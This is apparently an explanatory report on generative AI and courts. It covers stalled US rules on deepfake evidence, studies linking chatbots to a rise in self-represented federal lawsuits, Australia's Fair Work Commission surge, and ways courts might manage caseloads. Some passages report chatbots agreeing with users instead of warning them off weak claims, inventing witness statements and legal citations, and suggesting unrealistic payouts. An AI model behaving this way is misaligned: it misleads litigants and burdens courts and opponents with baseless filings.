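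The proposal by Rebecca Delfino, a law professor in Los Angeles, would go furthest. The judge alone would decide whether a recording is authentic, and would instruct the jury to accept that decision. This would stop lawyers from casting baseless doubt on genuine recordings. But a judge's mistake would also bind the jury, even if new evidence of forgery emerged at trial. In a criminal case, a defendant could fairly complain that the judge had taken a decisive question of fact away from the jury. The committee's draft avoids this problem by letting the opponent contest authenticity again at trial.

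### How both proposals stalled

The committee was always more interested in a rule for evidence acknowledged to be AI-generated than in one for deepfakes. In an early discussion, Judge Richard Sullivan was "more confident" that machine-generated evidence needed a rule, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*. On deepfakes, the committee noted that courts had handled forgeries for years under the existing rules. Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* reports that some experts found this approach too cautious.

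In May 2025 the committee voted 8–1 to publish Rule 707 for comment, with the Justice Department opposed. It kept working on Rule 901(c) without publishing it, so that a finished text would be ready if deepfakes became common in court. They are already common elsewhere, and Law360's *Deepfake Mocks Judge Spearheading Judiciary Deepfake Rule* reports that a video on social media portrays Furman as a maniacal Nazi. But only 15 of the 931 judges who answered the Federal Judicial Center's survey had seen a deepfake challenge.

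On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance either rule. Members disagreed about whether AI fakes differ enough from older forgeries to need a rule of their own. One pointed out that offering a deepfake is already a crime. Another argued that people make fabricated content every day and that it would inevitably reach the courts. The members agreed to hear from technical experts and practising lawyers in the autumn. Furman noted that Rule 901(c) could not have taken effect before December 2028 even if the committee had published it that summer.

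At the same meeting, the committee approved for public comment an amendment that would write the "more likely than not" standard into the general rule on admissibility. The amendment would not settle the deepfake question, because it applies only where no other rule provides otherwise, and the authentication rule has its own lower standard.

The expert panels met in Boston on 15 October 2026. LCJ had asked the committee, in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, to consider whether either rule was necessary. On Rule 707, the panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). On deepfakes, specialists from OpenAI and Meta warned that it would become increasingly difficult to tell whether audio and video are authentic, a warning also covered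 in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

Their warning supports having a rule, but it also shows a weakness in the draft. If experts cannot tell whether a recording is authentic, a judge cannot tell by studying it either. The judge will have to rely on phones, call records and witnesses, and that evidence will limit how well the rule works.

The committee still appeared split after the panels, according to Baker Botts. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. It attributes this to concerns about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

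### What states have done

States can act without waiting for the federal committee, though many use the federal rules as a model. Louisiana's Act 250, passed in 2025, requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. A lawyer whose client brings in a suspicious voicemail would have to ask where it came from and perhaps look at the phone. The lawyer is the person best placed to make the first check, and would do so before the other side has spent anything. But the duty applies only to lawyers, so a similar law in California would not have covered the plaintiffs in *Mendones*, who did not have a lawyer.

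In 2025, California's legislature considered SB 11, a bill that would have required the state's Judicial Council to study how AI affects evidence and develop rules for screening it. The bill did not become law that year.

Courts can also change the law through their decisions. Capra told the committee about a New York appeals court that excluded a video as a deepfake that nobody had properly authenticated. A dissenting judge objected that the ruling would force everyone who offers a video to prove it is not a deepfake. Under the committee's draft, the party challenging the video would first have had to offer evidence that it was fake.

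## Has generative AI increased the number of lawsuits?

AI may be leading more people to file lawsuits. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager who wanted to sue four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son. He contacted about 80 lawyers and legal organisations, but none took the cases. In early 2025 he and his son used AI to draft the complaints and filed them without a lawyer.

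One story can't show how often this happens. Two studies have looked for the effect in the records of the US federal courts.

### The rise in self-represented cases

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) uses records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases going back to fiscal year 2005, matched to 46 million docket entries. Each entry records one event in a case, such as a motion or an order. The study excludes prisoners' cases, which follow different rules, and mass litigation, in which thousands of people sue over the same product.

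| Fiscal year (October to September) | Self-represented cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022, yearly average | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

In fiscal 2025 the courts received about 31,170 more civil cases than the earlier average, a rise of 14%. Self-represented cases made up 18,280 of the increase, or 59%. The rest of the increase implies that cases with lawyers on both sides grew by about 7%, although Shah and Levy describe them as essentially flat.

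Nearly all the growth in self-representation is among people who sue. Cases in which only the plaintiff had no lawyer averaged 19,705 a year from 2015 to 2022 and reached 39,167 in 2025. Cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found almost the same rise. Across about 2.8 million cases, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 16.94% afterwards. Both studies rely heavily on the same Federal Judicial Center database, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. *The New Pro Se* also appears under the title *Artificial Access to Justice*, which makes it easy to count twice.

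The studies differ more on the total number of lawsuits. Cohen-Sasson found that the average number of civil cases per quarter rose only 2.9%, and that cases brought by lawyers fell 3.2%. The results differ partly because his average includes 2023, when little had changed, while the 14% rise is for fiscal 2025 alone.

Press reports quote different measures of the share of cases with self-represented litigants. Law360 Pulse says the share roughly doubled, which is true of the last quarter of fiscal 2025, when it reached 22.3%. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* puts it at about a third, but that figure includes appeals and presumably prisoners' cases.

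### How cheaper drafting could produce more lawsuits

Shah and Levy use a simple economic model to explain how AI could have this effect. A person with a claim hires a lawyer if the fee is less than the extra money the lawyer would probably win plus the value of the work she would avoid. Suppose a lawyer would charge the homeowner in the roof case $10,000, win her an extra $8,000 on average and save her work she values at $4,000. The lawyer is worth $12,000 to her, so she hires him. If a chatbot helps her do well enough alone that the lawyer would win her only $7,000 more and save her work she values at $1,500, he is worth only $8,500 and she represents herself.

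For a whole type of case, the model gives:

rise in the self-represented share ≈ *a* × *f*(*p*)

Here *a* is the amount by which AI lowers a lawyer's value to a litigant, *p* is the lawyer's price, and *f*(*p*) is the share of litigants, per dollar of value, for whom a lawyer was only just worth the price. In the example, *a* is $3,500. If 2% of litigants fall in each $1,000 band of value above the price, the self-represented share rises by seven percentage points.

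The formula describes people who give up their lawyers. The model also allows for people like Zhong, who would otherwise not have sued. Most of the additional plaintiffs are probably new, since the number of cases with lawyers has not fallen much, if at all. But many people may have dropped their lawyers while other clients took their places.

Under the model, AI should have its largest effect where many people already managed without a lawyer. To test this, Shah and Levy split 86 case types at the midpoint of their self-represented shares before AI. The 48 "simple" types include civil rights (51% self-represented) and foreclosure (31%). The 38 "complex" types include patents (3%) and insurance disputes like the roof case (5%). The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple types and barely changed in the complex ones.

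Some of that contrast is arithmetic. If self-represented cases grew by half in every type while other cases stayed the same, the self-represented share would rise by nine points in a type that began at 30%, but by only two in one that began at 5%. The study's docket figures suggest that something like this happened. Dividing the number of docket entries per court by the number per case gives the number of cases, which by the second quarter of 2025 had grown by about 88% in the simple types and 80% in the complex ones. AI may therefore have helped with complex cases more than the shares suggest, although the complex types also include a burst of immigration suits in Vermont.

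Self-representation seems to have barely increased in some specialised fields. Cohen-Sasson found that the self-represented share rose by 7.44 percentage points in civil rights cases and by 8.28 points in a broad group of other claims under federal statutes, but by only 0.14 points in intellectual property cases, a very small rise even allowing for the low starting point.

### Signs of AI in the complaints

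More direct evidence comes from the text of complaints. Shah and Levy randomly selected 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran all 1,600 through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. They flagged a complaint if Pangram gave any probability above zero that AI had generated it.

Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, or 0.1%. It then flagged 2 of the 200 from 2023, 7 of those from 2024, 21 of those from 2025 and 36 (18%) of those from early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the true figure for early 2026 could be between about 13% and 24%.

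The 1,600 documents in the study are complaints of all kinds, including those that lawyers wrote. They come from an archive whose contributors are mostly lawyers, journalists and researchers, so it probably underrepresents complaints by people without lawyers. Law firms probably wrote some of the flagged complaints. The 18% therefore does not measure the share of self-represented plaintiffs who use AI, which could be much higher. People often misread this result. For example, Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a critique of the study, describes the documents as filings by self-represented litigants.

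Georgetown Law also objects that the published test of Pangram's accuracy did not use legal text. The 800 older complaints largely resolve this objection, since they are legal text and produced one false alarm. Its objection that detectors wrongly flag second-language writers more often than native speakers is harder to dismiss. The older complaints came mostly from lawyers, so they are weak evidence of how often Pangram would wrongly flag a self-represented immigrant. Pangram can also miss paraphrased AI text, which would make the 18% too low.

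Cohen-Sasson examined 12,842 complaints, all from self-represented plaintiffs, in the two groups of cases that had grown most. He scored each complaint for three features common in AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. After ChatGPT's release, the share of complaints with high scores rose by 13.9 percentage points among those that people wrote freely and by 4.3 points among those on standard court forms, which leave less room for a chatbot's prose.

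### More activity, similar outcomes

The outcomes of recent cases are hard to measure because many haven't ended yet. If half of all cases take six months and half take eighteen, the average is a year. But of the cases filed nine months ago, only the six-month ones have finished. A researcher who averaged only the finished cases would wrongly conclude that the courts had become twice as fast.

Shah and Levy avoid this by including only cases that began at least 180 days before their data end on 31 December 2025. They then measure the share of those cases that finished within 180 days, so old and recent cases have the same time to finish. But the method can't show how slower cases turn out.

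By this measure, self-represented cases finish about as quickly as they did from 2015 to 2019. The outcomes of those that finish within 180 days have not changed much either.

| Outcome | Before AI | Since AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismisses the case | about 60% | 63% |
| Parties settle | about 20% | about 23% |
| Self-represented party loses | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented party wins | under 1% | under 1% |

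Georgetown Law sees a possible improvement because losses fell and settlements rose. But a dismissal is usually a loss too, and the combined share of losses and dismissals fell only from 79% to 76%. Settlements in the first 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500, or about five additional dismissals for every two additional settlements. Nobody has measured what the additional settlements were worth, and some may be small payments to end a case.

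Cases don't last longer, but more happens in them. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before generative AI, because there were nearly twice as many cases and the average number of entries in each rose from 16.9 to 23.3. These figures come from 54 of the 94 federal trial courts, and those 54 handle about 80% of self-represented cases. The average also rose in cases with lawyers, from 18.2 entries to 22.5, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

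Docket entries are a rough measure of work, because a notice that moves a hearing and a 200-page motion each count as one entry. The total also includes entries from the opponent and the court, so the rise doesn't measure only what self-represented people submit.

Cohen-Sasson reports that, among freely written complaints in cases that have ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of those with a high score for signs of AI and 53.6% of the rest. The high-scoring complaints had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.40 for the others. He suggests that a chatbot can supply legal language more easily than the specific facts a federal complaint needs. It may also encourage weak claims, since it tends to agree with its user where a lawyer might have advised against suing.

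The gap in dismissals may be partly an artefact of timing. Signs of AI became more common each year, so the high-scoring complaints are more recent on average. Recent cases that have already ended are disproportionately those that ended quickly, as early dismissals do. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that unfinished cases could distort his results, but he does not apply the 180-day correction, which would show how much of the gap remains.

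The two studies are compatible even if the whole gap is real. High-scoring complaints make up less than a fifth of the completed cases he compared, so their extra dismissals would raise the overall dismissal rate by only one or two percentage points.

He found no significant difference in wins. Plaintiffs with high-scoring complaints won 6.4% of the cases that ended in a judgment for one side, compared with 8.4% for the others. The 6.4% is three wins in 47 cases, which is far too few to support a conclusion. It also can't be compared with Shah and Levy's figure of under 1%, because theirs includes dismissed and settled cases.

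### Did AI cause the rise?

Shah and Levy state that they do not identify a causal effect. Everyone gained access to chatbots at the same time, so there is no comparison group without them. But they call the increase "technology-driven" in their conclusion, which goes further than their method allows. Their March 2026 working paper had not been peer reviewed when 404 Media covered it in *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*, and no revised version seems to have appeared by October.

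Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that nobody has shown whether AI is producing lawsuits that would not otherwise exist. People now use AI to write everything, so its use in complaints doesn't prove that plaintiffs needed it to sue. He points to economic hardship as another possible cause. Self-represented filings in federal court rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, a period that includes the Great Recession and predates generative AI chatbots. Georgetown Law gives a much larger rise, 42% from 2008 to 2012.

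Hardship on that scale would explain only part of the increase. A 13% rise on the earlier average is about 3,000 cases a year, or a sixth of the additional 18,280. A 42% rise would be about 9,700, or just over half. Hardship also fits poorly with the fall in the number of self-represented defendants. Georgetown Law argues that people who fall behind on debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer, which would have made that number rise.

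Another possible cause is the retreat of federal enforcement. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dismissed or scaled back 42 enforcement actions, according to Georgetown Law, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new litigation. People who once relied on these agencies may now sue for themselves, which could have contributed to the jump of about 10,000 cases in fiscal 2025. But this cannot explain why the self-represented share had already risen by three points in fiscal 2024, which ended before the new administration took office.

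More immigration detention could also account for some of the 2025 increase. Shah and Levy include petitions by immigration detainees among their case types, and more than half of these detainees had no lawyer before AI. They do not report how much this type of case grew.

Self-represented cases in Vermont's federal court rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024, and both immigration policy and AI seem to have contributed. Nearly all came from people asking a judge to order the immigration service to decide their delayed applications. Starting in 2023, applicants shared instructions online for drafting these suits with AI and filing them in Vermont, a small court with a reputation for speed. One guide on Reddit recommended drafting the suit with Microsoft's free Copilot, then paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check it.

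The delays gave these people a reason to sue, and a shared template might have worked without AI, but this is a rare case where plaintiffs publicly explained how they used a chatbot. Without Vermont, the national self-represented share in fiscal 2024 would have been only half a percentage point lower. Self-represented filings in 2025 exceeded their previous record in all but six states, so no single local event can explain the rise, though a national change in the economy or in federal policy still could.

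The timing fits the gradual spread of AI. Cohen-Sasson found that the self-represented share grew by 0.08 percentage points a year before ChatGPT's release and by 3.0 points a year afterwards. The share did not jump significantly at the release, which makes sense if people took time to learn what chatbots could do. But this method cannot separate the effect of AI from that of any other pressure that began around the same time and kept growing.

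Georgetown Law objects that the rise started in 2021, before ChatGPT. In one of the two datasets that Shah and Levy use, the share rose from 12.5% in fiscal 2021 to 14.1% in 2022. But it was also 14.1% in 2019, so this looks like a recovery from the pandemic. By 2025 it was 19.9%, well above what a recovery would explain.

Cohen-Sasson's figures give reason for more caution about the size of AI's effect. Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 afterwards, so the increase makes up about 35% of the later cases. Yet the share of complaints with visible signs of AI rose by only 9.8 points across his whole sample. Many plaintiffs probably use AI in ways that leave no trace, such as asking whether they have a claim at all, and other causes probably account for a good part of the increase.

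AI has probably increased the number of self-represented federal lawsuits, because other explanations fit the plaintiffs or the timing of the increase less well. However, these studies don't show that AI caused all 18,280 additional cases. A survey could reduce the uncertainty by asking new plaintiffs whether they had used AI, what for, and whether they had tried to find a lawyer first. It could also ask what they would have done without AI, though those answers would be less reliable.

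### State courts and British tribunals

Federal courts handle less than 10% of American civil litigation. Shah and Levy expect a larger effect in state courts, where the rules are simpler and the typical filing fee is about half the $405 charged in federal court. By March they had begun to collect state data but had no results to report.

This expectation is reasonable but not certain. If drafting was a smaller obstacle in state courts, removing it may bring in fewer new plaintiffs. Many people without lawyers in state courts are defendants in debt or eviction cases. AI may help more of them respond, which would add filings to existing cases without increasing the number of lawsuits.

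Lee's list of invented citations shows that people use AI in some British employment tribunal claims, but not whether AI has led more workers to bring claims. Testing this would require official claim numbers from before and after 2023, adjusted for changes in redundancies and employment law.

### Australia's Fair Work Commission

The clearest figures outside the United States come from Australia's Fair Work Commission, the national tribunal for workplace disputes. Its president, Justice Adam Hatcher, gave most of the yearly totals in a talk reported in QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission president reveals perfect storm as AI funding cuts hit* (2026). The exact 2024–25 total comes from his statement in HRD's *Fair Work Commission's 'workload is unsustainable' within current setup*.

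| Year to June | Applications |
|---|---|
| Before the rise, typical year | 30,000–31,000 |
| 2024 | 40,190 |
| 2025 | 44,075 |
| 2026 | 53,000–54,000 (forecast) |

The forecast looks sound. The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* reports that the commission received 44,039 applications in the ten months to April 2026. That is a rate of about 52,800 a year.

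Official quarterly counts also show growth in claims that an employer dismissed a worker for a prohibited reason, such as making a complaint. The Fair Work Commission reported 1,790 of these claims in its *Report to the Fair Work Ombudsman Apr–Jun 2025*, 2,120 in its *Report to the Fair Work Ombudsman Jul-Sep 2025* and 2,351 in its *Report to the Fair Work Ombudsman Oct-Dec 2025*. The quarterly total rose 31% in six months, although some of the rise could be seasonal.

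Law firms have also published figures, but these are not always independent evidence. Mondaq's *Rise Of AI “Slop” Fair Work Claims* gives increases of 62% for such dismissal claims and 41% for ordinary unfair dismissal claims. Both figures come from a speech Hatcher gave in February 2026, so they add detail to his account but do not confirm it.

Hatcher said "the only reasonable inference" was that AI was the main cause of the increase, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. He had noticed the same AI-generated language in many applications. He also tested ChatGPT by telling it that he had lost his job because of a complaint he had made a few years earlier. In under ten minutes it produced a ready-to-file application and a largely invented witness statement. It also gave $15,000 to $40,000 as a realistic amount to expect, though he thought the claim had no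 reasonable prospect of success.

The test shows that ChatGPT can make a weak claim easy to file and attractive to pursue, but it doesn't show how many applicants would not have applied without it. The Fair Work Commission's *General Manager statement* (May 2026) is more cautious than Hatcher. It notes that the increase coincided with more self-representation, tight budgets and staffing problems, and names AI as a further significant influence. Budget cuts might explain delays, but not why more people apply. Layoffs or new employment rights might explain that increase.

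The Next Web mentions similar reports from New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal and Australia's financial complaints authority. New matters at the state tribunal in New South Wales rose by 18% in 2025, according to the Industrial Relations Commission of NSW's *The Commission's Annual Report 2025 now available*. The announcement gives no cause, so the increase shouldn't count as evidence about AI.

The Australian figures make purely American explanations less convincing. The retreat of US federal enforcement, for example, cannot explain why Australian workers went to a tribunal in 2024. AI and inflation, by contrast, reached both countries at the same time.

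### Many new plaintiffs or a few heavy filers?

Easier drafting could increase filings by helping many people sue once or by helping a few people and companies file in bulk. In the federal courts, the existing evidence mostly points to many people suing once. Cohen-Sasson found that the plaintiff's name had not appeared earlier in his sample for 79.4% of the complaints with high AI scores, compared with 70.2% of the others. Some of these plaintiffs may have sued before in cases outside the sample. But the high-scoring complaints tend to be later, which allows more time for an earlier case to appear in the sample, so the true difference may be larger.

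Shah and Levy mention an unpublished analysis with similar findings. Existing self-represented litigants seem to be filing more suits, but newcomers add much more to the total. The analysis identifies litigants by surname alone, so it can mistake different people with the same surname for one person.

A small group of cases could still account for much of the extra activity. The average number of docket entries per case rose from 16.9 to 23.3, but it would have risen just as much if 19 cases in 20 had stayed at 16.9 and the twentieth had about 145. The study gives no median, which would help to distinguish a general change from a few extreme cases. A defence lawyer described one such case to Law360 Pulse, in which the plaintiff filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently with AI, before the judge threw it out.

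The federal studies can provide little evidence about bulk filing by firms. Shah and Levy excluded mass litigation from their data with good reason, since it would have hidden the trend among ordinary plaintiffs. In one such episode, the federal court in northern Florida recorded 196,000 self-represented filings in fiscal 2020, nearly five times the national total for 2025. That was before ChatGPT, so bulk filing doesn't depend on generative AI. But the exclusion means that the study would also miss a new wave of automated mass claims.

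Debt collection in state courts is the most likely place to find an increase. According to Georgetown Law, which also refers to studies of AI use by corporate filers, a handful of companies bring most of the predatory suits there. These companies hope to win by default when the debtor doesn't respond. They already used standard forms and needed little help with drafting, so AI may have changed their costs less than an individual's. There seems to be no published count of how many suits they have filed because of AI.

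In Australia, some of the growth may come from paid agents, who represent workers for a fee. Mondaq's *New Legislation To Address AI And The Fair Work Commission's Caseload Challenge* names both agents and AI as causes of the increase that a June 2026 bill is meant to address. An agent using a chatbot could prepare many more applications than before, and each would appear in the totals as a different worker's claim. The Fair Work Commission could test this by publishing how many applications the busiest agents have filed each year since 2022.

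## How can courts handle more filings without shutting people out?

Some of the people who now sue without a lawyer have good claims they would once have dropped. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, gives the example of Eloisa Veles, a housekeeper hired by a New York family for $600 a week and then paid $300. American lawyers charge $292 an hour on average, so one hour would have cost her nearly all the missing money. She may not even have known she had a legal claim. She could learn from a chatbot that this looks like a breach of contract, and then use it to draft the claim.

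The justice gap is the difference between the legal help people need and the help they get. According to figures Arbel collects, Americans leave about 120 million legal problems unresolved each year. About three quarters of low-income Americans face significant civil legal problems, and 92% of those problems get little or no legal aid. Legal aid offices turn away 1.8 million people a year because they lack funding. He warns that such estimates are unreliable, and many of these problems would never become lawsuits. But the World Justice Project's 2025 index also suggests a large gap, ranking the United States 112th of 143 countries for accessible and affordable civil justice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026).

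The cost and effort of suing also kept out people with weak or malicious claims. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, expects "many more civil claims because AI can create them for free" (Tomlinson and Meers, *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, 2026). Each one will take up the opponent's and the court's time.

### What weak cases cost

The best figures on how such cases end are in *The Rise of AI Assisted Pro Se Employment Litigation*, by Baker Donelson, a law firm that defends employers. They come from the legal data company Lex Machina. In federal employment cases that ended between 2023 and 2025, defendants won more than 40 times as often as self-represented plaintiffs. Only 29% of the self-represented cases settled, compared with 77% of cases in which the plaintiff had a lawyer. On these figures, fewer than 2% of self-represented plaintiffs won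 a judgment.

Lawyers turn down weak cases, so the difference in settlements doesn't show how much a lawyer would have helped the workers who represented themselves. A loss also doesn't always mean that the employer did nothing wrong. Nearly half of the self-represented cases ended on procedural grounds alone, and a worker who misses a deadline may still have suffered discrimination.

Baker Donelson expects employers to pay more to defend these cases but gives no dollar figure. In one Oklahoma dispute, Oscar Brownfield, a substitute teacher and wrestling coach, used AI to write a motion that cited invented cases. According to Bloomberg Government, the school district's lawyers asked for $7,000 for reviewing and answering it, and the judge fined him $500. But a person who files a bad motion may still have a case worth hearing. In April 2026, Brownfield was preparing for trial on his main claim,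 that the district had removed him illegally.

The firm also says that AI keeps weak cases alive longer. Federal records don't support this for the first six months of a case, since Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases finish about as quickly as before. But AI can make a case harder to settle. In Kim (2026), *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits*, Judge Allison Goddard describes a plaintiff who had slipped in a store and wanted $700,000, far more than the claim was worth. Goddard suspected the figure came from ChatGPT and had to explain why it was wrong.

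Judge Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal trial judge in Minnesota, calls the rise in AI-assisted filings "an existential threat to the federal courts". The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare* recounts one of his cases, which the New York Times had reported. Donald Sauve sued his former wife, her lawyer and a state judge after a divorce. Schiltz's court dismissed his handwritten complaint within a month for lack of jurisdiction. Three months later Sauve returned with a typed complaint and 50 further filings, prepared with ChatGPT and Claude. Court staff had to read and catalogue them all before Schiltz dismissed the case again, in a 14-page ruling.

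Other judges find that AI makes their work easier. Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, told Kim that she gets through AI-drafted motions faster than those people write themselves, because she can follow the argument. She still has to watch for invented cases. The time she saves on each document may not offset the increase in documents. Self-represented cases now produce 158% more docket entries per court than before AI, so the average time per entry would have to fall by about 61% to keep the total time the same.

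### Why delay can come suddenly

A simple model from queueing theory shows why a court can seem to cope with more work and then fall behind quickly. If cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, then:

average time in the system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

Suppose a judge can decide 20 motions a month. If 17 arrive a month, the average motion takes a third of a month from filing to ruling. If 19 arrive, it takes a whole month. About 12% more motions, which raises the judge's load from 85% to 95% of capacity, triples the time to a ruling.

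| Motions arriving each month | Share of capacity | Average time to a ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 days |
| 17 | 85% | 10 days |
| 19 | 95% | 1 month |
| 19.8 | 99% | 5 months |

This happens because the judge can't save unused time from a quiet week for a busy one. She soon clears the backlog from a busy week if she has plenty of spare time, but with very little, she is still working through it when the next busy week begins. At 20 motions a month or more, the backlog keeps growing.

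In the same model, if 19 motions arrive each month and the judge can decide 22 instead of 20, the average time falls back to ten days. So saving judges even a little time can shorten delays considerably when a court is near capacity.

Real courts are more flexible than this model. They have many judges, who can take urgent matters first and work faster when they are busy. Federal resolution times have not yet changed, which may mean that the courts still have spare capacity or that judges now spend less time on each case. Arbel cites research by Bert Huang, who found that appeal judges scrutinised civil cases less closely after a surge in administrative ones. If the same thing is happening now, mistakes will increase before delays do.

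State courts may have more room for more filings than their staff feel they have. Overall caseloads are still below pre-pandemic levels, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Meeting operational demands in a changing environment*. But half of the court professionals in the 2026 survey it describes reported rising caseloads, more complex cases and persistent backlogs.

### More judges, or fewer cases

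Appointing more judges would add capacity without shutting anyone out. But only Congress can add permanent federal judgeships, and Shah and Levy note that the number of district judgeships has grown only modestly since 1990. Arbel calculates that even if Congress gave the federal courts all $2.7 billion the country spends on civil legal aid, their $9.4 billion budget would rise by only about 30%. He thinks that would be far too little, because he considers it plausible that litigation will double.

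So far the increase has been much smaller. Federal civil cases in fiscal 2025 were 14% above their long-run average. In the queue example, a court at 95% of capacity needs only 10% more capacity to cut the time a case takes by two thirds. Modest funding could therefore help a good deal, at least until filings rise again. Courts could also hire clerks, which doesn't require new judgeships. In a spring 2025 survey of 443 state and local court judges and staff, 68% reported staff shortages, according to LawSites' *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025).

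If lawmakers don't pay for more capacity, courts may reduce demand instead. Arbel compares this to a thermostat. When the caseload rises too far, judges and legislators tighten the rules until it falls. After a surge of prisoners' lawsuits in the early 1990s, Congress required prisoners to go through the prison's own complaints process before suing. In 2013 the Supreme Court chose a stricter test for workers who say that an employer retaliated against them, partly because it feared that an easier test would encourage frivolous claims. Rules like these also stop good claims. Arbel worries that AI will help people reach a court for the first time, only for them to find that the court has narrowed their rights in order to control its workload.

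A higher filing fee is the simplest way to reduce demand, and it would do the most harm to poor people. It deters people who have little chance of winning, but it also blocks strong claims from people who can't afford it, while richer people can still file several weak ones. Arbel rejects the idea that people with strong claims could borrow the fee, since many poor people struggle to get credit and would still owe the money if they lost. Courts can waive the fee for the poorest, so an increase would hurt people who earn slightly too much for a waiver.

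Page limits would do less harm. In *Allen v. Casper* (2026), which Baker Donelson describes, a plaintiff without a lawyer filed a 112-page brief full of invented cases. A 25-page limit would have spared everyone most of that reading. Arbel objects that writing briefly takes skill and time, and that AI can get round a limit because it summarises so well. The second objection supports limits, because they exist to save the judge's reading time and do so even if a chatbot shortens the filing. The chatbot may cut the wrong facts, so a judge should be able to allow extra pages. The court would also have to limit the number of filings, or someone like Sauve could send more.

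### Screening out weak cases and repeat filers

Since 2009 every federal complaint has had to set out facts that make the claim plausible. Arbel compares this to a "proof-of-work" test, in which people show they are serious by spending effort. A plaintiff who takes the trouble to write a detailed complaint probably believes in the case. A chatbot undermines the test because it can turn a vague grievance into a detailed complaint in minutes, and it may invent some of the details. Arbel also cites research that found the plausibility rule had little effect on filing except among plaintiffs without lawyers. If courts demanded more detail, they would mainly burden honest people who write their own complaints.

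Courts would do better to screen for problems that good writing can't hide. A clerk or magistrate judge could check whether the court has jurisdiction, whether the deadline has passed and whether a worker first complained to the right agency. Since nearly half of the self-represented employment cases in the Lex Machina figures ended on procedural grounds, an early check could spare many employers the cost of a full defence. The check would take staff time and end some good claims over a missed formality, but most of those claims would probably have failed later anyway, and early notice would give plaintiffs a better chance to fix the problem.

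Federal judges can already dismiss frivolous suits by people who have asked for a fee waiver. Davis Wright Tremaine's *AI-Generated Claims Become Litigation Pressure* (2026) recommends checking such cases for frivolousness. But if courts look for weak claims mainly among people who can't pay the $405 filing fee, equally weak suits by people who can pay it will last longer.

A judge can order people who keep filing baseless suits to get permission before they start another. Davis Wright Tremaine recommends such orders only where there is a documented pattern of abuse, not merely because someone has no lawyer. The orders require few court resources, but they will not do much about the overall increase in filings, since most of it seems to come from people suing for the first time.

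Schiltz went further with Sauve and ordered that any future filings from him be "shredded without any additional notice". This saves more time than a permission requirement, under which a judge at least reads each new claim, but it is riskier. If Sauve ever sends the court a valid claim, nobody will know, and an appeals court will have nothing to review.

In *Thomas v. Delaware Technical and Community College* (2025), after the plaintiff had made more than 49 filings, the judge told the college that it need not answer any more unless ordered to, Baker Donelson reports. The plaintiff could still file, and the college no longer had to pay lawyers to reply. But the judge can no longer rely on the college's lawyers to check the plaintiff's citations.

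### Simpler courts, drafting tools and citation checks

Shah and Levy suggest sending more of the simple cases to magistrate judges or lower courts. Magistrate judges serve fixed terms, and courts can appoint them without a Senate vote. They already do much of the early work in civil cases, but they generally need both sides' consent to decide a whole case. Moving work to them would relieve district judges but would not help much if the magistrate judges are also busy.

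A case that is simple to file may still be important. The "simple" group in the study includes civil rights and foreclosure cases, in which people may be suing the government or trying to keep their homes. If all of these went to judges without lifetime appointments, the cases that may most need independent judges would no longer get the most independent ones. Courts could instead sort by the issue in dispute, giving a disagreement over a deadline to a magistrate judge and a claim of police violence to a district judge.

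Shah and Levy also raise the possibility of a new court that would mainly use AI to handle the simplest cases, but a simpler forum may have limited benefits. Australia's Fair Work Commission and Britain's employment tribunals were both meant to be easy to use without a lawyer, and the commission is now struggling with a surge in applications. Making it easier to sue helps people with good claims, but the new court could also fill up with cases.

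Courts could help people write better claims. The federal courts already publish standard complaint forms. An approved drafting tool could ask the plaintiff questions in ordinary language, warn her about deadlines and cite only cases it had found in a database. According to Bloomberg Government, law schools including Cornell and Stanford use AI tools to teach low-income people about their rights and how to conduct a case. Courts would find it harder to offer such a tool because they must stay neutral. If the program suggested a tenant's best argument, her landlord could fairly complain. An error in the tool could also spoil thousands of claims before anybody noticed. The tool should therefore be optional, which would also protect people without internet access and those whose problems don't fit its questions.

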